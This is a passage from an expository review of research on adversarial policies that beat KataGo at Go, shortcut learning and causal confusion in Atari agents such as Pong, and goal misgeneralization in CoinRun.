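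KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019, has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search combines them to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and each addition is a visit. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

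V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already searched after move c, and π(c) is the policy head's probability for c. S is the number of positions searched from a given position, including that position, and α sets how much the search explores.

Suppose α is 1 and the search has looked at 40 positions after move A and 9 after move B, so S(x) is 50. A has an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5, which gives 0.60 + 0.5 × 7/41, or about 0.69. B has an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, which gives 0.50 + 0.3 × 7/10, or 0.71. The search explores B next, although A has the higher average value. When its visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

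KataGo learns by self-play. Its policy head learns to predict the result of the search, and its value head learns to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits per move, better than any human. With 512 visits, its estimated rating is over 600 points above that of the best human player, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 97 games in 100.

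### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained a much smaller network to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position during training and play, but it could not read the weights.

In self-play, the search predicts the opponent's moves with the player's own network. The adversary's search instead drew each of KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy head. This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. A slower version ran a complete KataGo search for every simulated reply.

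The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weaker KataGo networks and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. In the later stages of the second attack, they also gradually increased KataGo's search.

Wang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that their adversaries beat KataGo simply by playing better Go, which would not reveal any particular weakness. A novice on the team defeated both adversaries. The second also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

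### The passing rule

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo lost because it scored nothing for empty points in areas that still contained enemy stones, even dead ones.

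KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

To test whether passing caused the defeats, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside completely safe territory. The same adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, so passing was necessary for this attack. The modified program was about as strong as the original in ordinary play, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search.

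KataGo's pass would often be reasonable between humans, who agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. But Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and the network receives the rules in force as input. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged these positions because they were so unlike those in self-play. Forbidding the pass prevents the losing move without correcting the evaluation behind it, so it doesn't test that explanation.

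The rule also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so a player with no other useful move should pass. The modified KataGo can't pass, so it plays the losing move. Another adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the modified program but lost to the original.

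### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the modified KataGo, and it learned what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary first plays a small group that appears dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually join into a closed ring. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, then fills its remaining liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

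KataGo could usually have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started to encircle the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have escaped with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, its value head typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until very late, often until one move before the capture.

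The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its results depended on KataGo's search budget:

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing restricted | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Passing restricted | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

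The last two figures are imprecise because they come from 50 games each. With 36 wins in 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 84 per cent. The two figures also understate how often KataGo reached a losing position. The adversary lost nine games at a million visits, but in five of them it had a winning position before making a mistake. KataGo therefore fell into a losing position in at least 46 of the 50 games.

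Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised that estimate, which lowers the share to about 10 per cent. A version of the adversary trained for about half as long won 94 per cent of games against the restricted program at 4,096 visits.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. These rates are low, but its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and these programs often played different moves.

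Human players did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

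The attack therefore doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves. Several programs misjudge the same kind of shape, so a shared cause is more likely than a fault specific to KataGo. The open-source ones all search in a similar way, learn by self-play and use convolutional networks.

### Too little search

Search can correct a bad evaluation only if it looks far enough ahead. KataGo's value head rates the ring as safe, and the search relies on that rating unless it reaches the position in which the ring is captured, where the loss is obvious.

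The falling win rates in the table suggest that search helps, but they could have other causes. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more. Deeper search might also lead KataGo to form fewer rings without making it better at judging them.

To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. They then varied only the amount of search. With its original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It preferred a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. More search therefore directly improves its judgement of these positions.

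Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against up to 131,072. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in wins against weaker search. The adversary had probably learned to make the capture unavoidable further in advance.

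Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and reran it on them with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Extra search is not a practical fix, since even ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search compensates for the bad evaluation when the trap is shallow, but it doesn't correct the evaluation.

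### Missing training positions

Large rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training may have included too few of them. In December 2022, Wu set about 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games to start from positions taken from the cyclic attack. He included contrasting examples in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more variants.

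By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, after which it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them more often along one side of the board than in a corner. The extra training reduced its win rate against the older network it had first beaten from 97 to 56 per cent.

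Tseng and colleagues continued the contest with two newer networks. They trained one cyclic adversary against a succession of KataGo releases and called it "continuous". Another built larger rings, and they called it "big". They also found an attack without rings, the gift attack. The results were:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
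| May 2023 | Original cyclic, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, the adversary has a group that should die because it has only one eye. KataGo needlessly adds a stone beside one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo cannot then recapture one stone, because that would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, and the group lives. In a game described on the team's web page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98 per cent by move 24. It gave away two stones on move 344, which revived a large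 group, then repeated the mistake on move 366 and lost the game.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this repetition rule forbids, so it had the relevant information. The gift attack works only against modest search, and its win rate falls steeply beyond about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. For the attack to work, KataGo must search the area enough to consider the gift but not enough to find the refutation, and a human player has little control over how much it searches there.

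Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the table shows that this worked against those two adversaries. The big adversary was then trained from the retrained 2023 adversary, and needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network. Pelrine successfully copied its strategy on the third attempt, against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Copying the continuous attack had taken more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

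Supplying the missing positions removes each attack, so their absence is a cause of the individual failures. But KataGo did not learn a general rule for judging rings from these examples, even though the variants look alike to a human and the same defence works against all of them.

Wang and colleagues had hoped that further adversarial training might make attacks impractical by raising the compute they require. They guessed from the training curve that reaching a 90 per cent win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. The later adversaries reached win rates of 65 and 75 per cent with far less additional training. The comparison is loose because the newer networks also had a different design, but it gives no sign that attacks were becoming impractical.

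The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project had just begun to release, so their win rates may not hold for later versions.

### Training against one fixed attacker

KataGo's official training included very few attack positions, and its developer chose them by hand from attacks others had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method. In each of nine rounds, they trained a victim with 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, then retrained the adversary against the new victim.

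With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it trained on and kept its resistance to earlier ones. But after the ninth round of defence, the ninth adversary still won 59 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536. The training also made the victim slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo network beat it in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

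All nine adversaries descended from the original cyclic one, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers that had never played the intermediate victims. One started from an early version of the adversary that did not yet use rings, and it learned a ring attack with an elongated shape. It surrounds a ring held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them, then threatens to cut the ring at one of the gaps. The victim fills the gap, which uses up its own last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. This attacker was trained with less than 5 per cent of the victim's training compute and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The other new attacker won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

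Repeated training therefore gave some protection against new attackers when the victim searched more, much as population training slowed the attackers in Laser Tag. But the victim did not learn to evaluate rings in general. The ninth adversary won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, so two networks with different adversarial training still shared part of the weakness.

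The experiment doesn't rule out success with many more rounds or a wider range of attacks. The attacks were the bottleneck, taking 5,114 GPU-days compared with 282 for the defences. In three of the middle rounds, the adversary made little progress against a victim with as few as 16 visits, so the next victim trained against a weak opponent. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for less compute-intensive ways to generate varied attacks, since defending against any known attack was quick.

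### The convolutional architecture

A convolutional network computes each point's activations from nearby points, layer by layer, so information spreads gradually across the board. Wang and colleagues report that Wu suspects this causes a counting error. To judge a group's safety, the network must combine information about liberties along the whole group. In a ring, that information can travel back to its starting point. If the network doesn't track which liberties it has already counted, it may count them again. It might then treat a ring with five liberties as if it had ten, and rate it as very safe.

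Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the vulnerability to the cyclic attack by building a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two patches and exchanges information between all of them in each layer. They kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method, and trained the network from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and above it with 65,536.

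The program also won two of three games against professional players. The team's page *Vision transformer* attributes the loss partly to a complicated corner opening that earlier programs had also mishandled. KataGo had overcome this problem by training on hand-picked positions, which the new program was not trained on.

The original cyclic adversary, without further training, beat the transformer in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, and found this easier than attacking the newer KataGo networks.

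Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. A transformer could still learn to pass information from stone to stone and make the same counting error, so the result does not refute every version of Wu's explanation. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training a probe to estimate the number of liberties from the activations. If the probe were accurate for ordinary groups but overestimated the liberties of rings, the counting error would be much more plausible.

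The transformer's 16 layers might be too few to analyse a large ring, but lack of depth is a less likely explanation for its failures on smaller boards. It also lost to the attack on 13-by-13 boards. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position that contained a ring and that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate correctly fell to 1.7 per cent.

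A stronger reservation is that the adversary's full training, including its original training against KataGo, took 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times as many as the transformer's training. The attack is therefore poor evidence that beating a transformer takes little compute, but much better evidence that changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, particularly as the original adversary won some games without any retraining.

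Tseng and colleagues now regard the narrowness of self-play as a likely cause, but they did not test this by changing the training method. Such a test would require training a strong Go program in another way, such as against a varied population, and then mounting a new attack on it. In concurrent work that they cite, a hybrid of convolution and transformer layers evaluated a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it still made mistakes.

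### Activations at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the misjudgement inside KataGo's network. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken or unfinished one. In one pair, taken from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the liberties, the fate of each group or the best next moves. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

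Changing the stone is an environment intervention, and it rules out simpler explanations. The ring was doomed in both positions, so the network wasn't responding to a real difference in danger. The number of liberties was also the same. Changing whether the stones formed a closed loop was enough to change the network's evaluation.

For each pair, the researchers compared activations throughout the 40-block network, without any search. In the first pair, the two positions produced fairly similar activations at layer 25. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, especially two labelled M4 and K15, differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a second pair, which the researchers had constructed by hand. In a third pair, where the ring was safe, the difference was visible but fainter. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was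 already broken, and M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual.

They next kept the position with the ring fixed and compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training, the last two of which had trained on cyclic positions. At layer 26, the most recent version differed from the network they had attacked in the same few channels. Adversarial training had much the same effect on these channels as breaking the ring. The other versions serve as a control, because a similar amount of ordinary training had changed the activations much less.

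This links M4 and K15 to the ring but does not show that they cause the bad evaluation. The networks with and without adversarial training began to differ noticeably around layers 16 to 22, before layer 26, so the two channels may only pass on an earlier error. They may also respond to the ring without affecting the value head. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these channels may not be the root cause.

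Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues ablated or resampled the channels. Activation resampling, which other researchers have used on a maze agent, would suit these pairs because the positions differ by only one stone. A researcher could run the network on the broken ring, record M4 and K15, and insert those values while the network evaluates the complete ring. If its estimated chance of winning fell to the correct level, the channels' usual values would be necessary for the mistake. To test sufficiency, the researcher could insert the values from the complete ring while the network evaluates the broken one and check whether it becomes overconfident.

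If neither experiment changed the evaluation, the network might also carry the error in other channels, or M4 and K15 might be a side effect. Two randomly chosen channels could be used as a control. Repeating the experiment on whole layers, from about layer 16 onwards, could show where the error first appears.

Correcting KataGo's errors in a few prepared positions would not show whether the channels matter in play. To test that, the researcher would have to edit the channels throughout games against the cyclic adversary, check that KataGo still played ordinary Go well, and then retrain the adversary against the edited network.

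## Atari agents that fail when the game is made easier

Researchers had to train an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, but many agents that play Atari games well fail after a much simpler change, often one that makes the game easier for a person. The best-studied case is Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down at opposite edges of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's result is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

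### The paddle and the ball

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the paddle follows the ball. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which is larger than the ball and, unlike the ball, doesn't flicker.

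The researchers discovered this shortcut in an agent whose policy they had converted into a decision tree, a chain of readable if-then tests. In the position they examined, the agent's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. To test whether ordinary networks did the same, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The decision-tree agent and the agents trained on screen images both fell to the level of random play.

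Hiding the paddle removes something that was on the screen throughout training, and the unfamiliar image might itself cause the network to fail. A gentler intervention, the lazy enemy, leaves every object in view. The opponent returns the ball as usual, then keeps its paddle still until the agent has hit the ball back. The ball moves exactly as it does in the ordinary game, so a player who watches it should do at least as well.

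In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train agents on ordinary Pong. These agents averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. Agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

### Why saliency maps misled observers

A saliency map colours each part of the screen according to how strongly it affects the network's output. Maps of the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents tracked the ball and aimed it past the opponent. But an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball could produce much the same map, because the map doesn't show what the network uses each part of the screen for.

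Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already warned against reading too much into such maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments.

Most saliency methods blur or grey out pixels, producing images the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead, which kept the screen legitimate. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel. If the network recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved too, but it faded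 when they moved the tunnel left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with a fixed number, a decreasing one or random ones. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the maps barely changed. The researchers also had the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more strongly when they were close to the player, but found no meaningful relationship when they measured it. They concluded that saliency maps can be used to form hypotheses about an agent but not to confirm them.

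### Simplified games and human players

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether Pong was a special case. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so they changed the games by editing the console's memory during play. In Pong, one memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed. When its sign shows the ball moving towards the agent, their program keeps the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. Finding the right cell to edit can take care, because Pong stores the opponent's position in two cells and immediately undoes any change to one of them. The HackAtari collection now contains 224 variations of 33 games.

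Most of the variations are simplifications. An agent that fails at a harder game may only lack the skill for it, but added difficulty can't explain a failure at an easier one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues count a change as a simplification if people play at least as well after it. To test the changes, they recruited players online and analysed results from 128 of them on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a changed version for 15.

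The agents came from six training algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The researchers tested them without further training on 32 variations of 17 games. Some of the results, before and after the change, were:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play after the change |
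|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 | 1 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
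| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 126 |

All six kinds of agent did much worse on the variations overall. IMPALA held up best and stayed above expert human players on average, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother updates may help, but they didn't test either explanation.

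People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Because everyone played the changed version last, some of the improvement may come from practice. In Pong, the players were too weak for their results to show much about whether the lazy enemy makes the game easier for a good player. The agents trained against it are better evidence that it doesn't make the game harder.

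### Other reasons for a drop in score

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is plausible for Pong, but scores can fall for other reasons.

In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo. Punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points, so agents stay at the bottom and fight. Without monkeys, they would have to climb, which they never learned to do. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the version without enemies. These agents couldn't have depended on the monkeys, but they scored 0 as well. They apparently never reached a reward they could learn from, since agents that started some episodes on a higher floor did learn to reach the baby. A score of 0 in this variation therefore shows that an agent lacks a skill, but not necessarily that it learned a shortcut.

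In Boxing, changing only the player's colour reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1. Two explanations are consistent with this drop. The agent may have learned to recognise its character by its shade of grey, since the network receives the screen in greyscale, or the new shade may simply have disrupted the network, much as tiny perturbations and changes in brightness disrupt other Atari agents.

Could unfamiliar input also explain the failure in Pong? Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, provide a useful comparison. They trained PPO agents on the same game with different kinds of input. One kind, object masks, blacks out everything except the objects. Binary masks also replace each object with a plain white box, class masks shade the boxes by type of object, and planes put each type in a separate image. The last kind of agent receives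 no image at all, only a list of the objects' positions, sizes and other properties. The scores were:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen images | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent that received a list lost every point to the lazy enemy, so a strange-looking image can't explain every failure. The list still contained an unfamiliar combination, a moving ball with a motionless enemy paddle, but the agent with object masks saw the same combination and lost only one point. This makes it much more likely that the failing agents depended on the enemy's paddle.

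A sharper test would repeat the same shot with the opponent's paddle frozen at different heights. If the agent uses that paddle to locate the ball, it should move higher when the paddle is higher. If the unfamiliar combination merely disrupts the network, the agent's errors need not follow the paddle's height.

Even this would not mean that the agent ignores the ball. Suppose it aims for the height

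t = λb + (1 − λ)e

where b is the ball's height, e is the opponent's and λ is the weight on the ball. Let λ be 0.8, so that the ball counts four times as much as the opponent. In ordinary play, the opponent might be 5 pixels away from the ball's height, which puts the agent's aim off by 1 pixel. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it still hits the ball. If the opponent freezes 90 pixels away, the aim is off by 18 pixels and the agent misses. A modest dependence on the wrong cue can therefore produce an almost total collapse.

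### Causal confusion

Choosing actions based on the paddle instead of the ball is causal confusion, like the maze agent's use of the floor to choose its turn. A cue that misleads in one situation can be useful in another, as Gajcin and Dusparic point out in *ReCCoVER* (2022). For example, a medical system should send a patient to urgent care because of a heart attack, not because of the arm pain that often comes with it, but it should consider arm pain when choosing a treatment for an injured arm.

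In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues identified causal confusion in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. If an expert Pong player usually keeps moving the paddle in the same direction for several frames, the program can predict most of the expert's moves by repeating the previous one. It then scores well on the recordings, but when it plays by itself, its paddle may drift to the edge of the screen. The expert rarely makes a bad move, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens after one.

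A reinforcement learning agent has an advantage here. It chooses its own moves, and each move is an intervention whose consequences it observes. An agent that only repeated its last move would soon lose points, and training would correct it. In the notation for interventions, it learns about

E[return | do(A = a), b, e]

which is the expected return from making move a when the ball is at height b and the opponent at height e.

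However, the intervention sets only the agent's move and does not change the relationship between b and e. The agent has no move that holds the opponent still while the ball approaches. The correlation of 0.996 came from random play, so more exploration of the same kind would hardly weaken it. The two heights differ when the opponent misses, but the ball is then at the far end of the screen, where the agent's position no longer affects the point. Almost any value of λ therefore earns the same return during training, so training does not push λ towards 1.

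Gajcin and Dusparic mention an earlier remedy that steers exploration towards states that contradict a suspected correlation. This can work only if the agent's actions can reach such states. In Pong they can't, so a person has to change the game to create them.

### Comparing policies that ignore different features

ReCCoVER is a method for finding spurious cues before an agent is deployed. It works on agents that observe named features, such as positions and colours. It first picks out critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it could move to next. In these states, the agent is often about to complete part of its task.

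At each critical state, the method sets one feature to a new value and lets the agent continue from there. With N features that can each take M values, there are N × M such changes, so the method keeps only those that lead to states the agent has rarely seen. It measures a state's novelty as 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to that state. A state visited 100 times has a novelty of 0.1, and one never visited has a novelty of 1.

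If the agent now does badly, it may have relied on a correlation that the change broke, or the change may have made the task harder. To distinguish these cases, Gajcin and Dusparic train a second network that contains many policies, each of which sees a different subset of the features, an idea they adapted from de Haan's work on imitation. For each training episode, the method picks a random subset, hides the other features and updates the policy for that subset. They then test all these policies in the same altered situation as the original agent. If one of them does much better than the agent, the task was still feasible, and the method proposes that policy's subset of features for that part of the game. If none does, the original agent's failure is weak evidence about its reasoning.

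Gajcin and Dusparic tried the method in a taxi game and a small traffic simulation. In both, it found states where the agent relied on a damaging correlation and identified other features to use there. The comparison is a better control than a drop in score, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about unfamiliar input, because an unfamiliar value can't disrupt a policy that doesn't see the altered feature. The method is also hard to scale if it considers every subset of features, because 5 features have 32 subsets and 20 have more than a million.

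### Agents built from named concepts

The decision-tree agent that exposed the Pong shortcut is a SCoBot, short for successive concept bottleneck agent. A concept bottleneck requires a network to base its decisions on quantities that a person can name. In a SCoBot, the first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and the second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree.

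Across nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as or better than agents trained on screen images. But the object list did not prevent the shortcut, and the score of −21 for a similar input is further evidence of this. The list's advantage is that a researcher can see the shortcut in the tree and remove the concept behind it.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which was almost guaranteed because its input was the same in both cases. Its score in ordinary Pong is more informative. It averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use every concept, so an agent doesn't need to see its opponent to win.

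Another remedy left the opponent in view but gave agents extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. These agents also learned to play without relying on the opponent. But extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In Skiing, where the player should pass between pairs of flags, a reward based on the distance to the flags taught an agent to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

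Most SCoBot experiments read the objects from the game's memory, with almost no errors. When the researchers simulated a poorer detector that missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents learned about as well in every game but Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes such agents built with components trained without human labels.

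In the larger HackAtari comparison, SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20 per cent. They lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Agents that worked from object lists or masks coped well with new colours, and the binary-mask agent scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. Changes to the rules or movements still caused large losses. When every car in Freeway was stopped, the scores of the object-mask and binary-mask agents both fell from 33 to 0.

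### Masks and memorised surroundings

Masks can prevent the Pong shortcut without anyone having to identify it beforehand. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that agents don't need a symbolic list of objects to avoid it. They suggest that masking, together with a convolutional network's bias toward local patterns, leads the agent to use the ball, because the ball touches its paddle. They did not test this mechanism separately, and Pong's background is so plain that it's unclear why removing it would matter. The outcome also varies between training runs. For binary masks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the score against the lazy enemy ran from −2 to 20.

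Masking can also encourage a different shortcut. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks, which object masks remove from view. Agents with object masks still scored 7,939 in the ordinary game, about the same as agents that saw the full screen (7,849). When the river's shape was changed, the full-screen agents scored 6,689, but the masked agents fell to 2,904. The masked agents had probably memorised where the banks were.

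## Agents that pursue the wrong goal in mazes and in CoinRun

The masked agents in River Raid played badly once the river changed shape. A policy can also remain skilled after such a change but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. Their agents scored badly in a new environment because they acted competently, but as if pursuing a different reward from the one they were trained on. This happened even though the designers had specified the training reward correctly.

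To distinguish this failure from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. One treats the policy as pursuing some goal R, and the other as following some rule d that aims at nothing in particular:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η gives the prior probability of each goal or rule. If the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, where researchers judge the goal from behaviour.

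### The moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game generates each level at random, which forces the agent to learn general skills. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in levels with the coin at a random reachable position, it generally ran or jumped past the coin and continued to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this agent as its example of goal misgeneralization.

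A policy that can't see the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often such a policy would miss it. The real agent missed the coin less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced it. Other agents, trained with the coin placed at random in 2 per cent of levels, failed far less often, and increasing that share reduced failures further.

An agent that runs past the coin could be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

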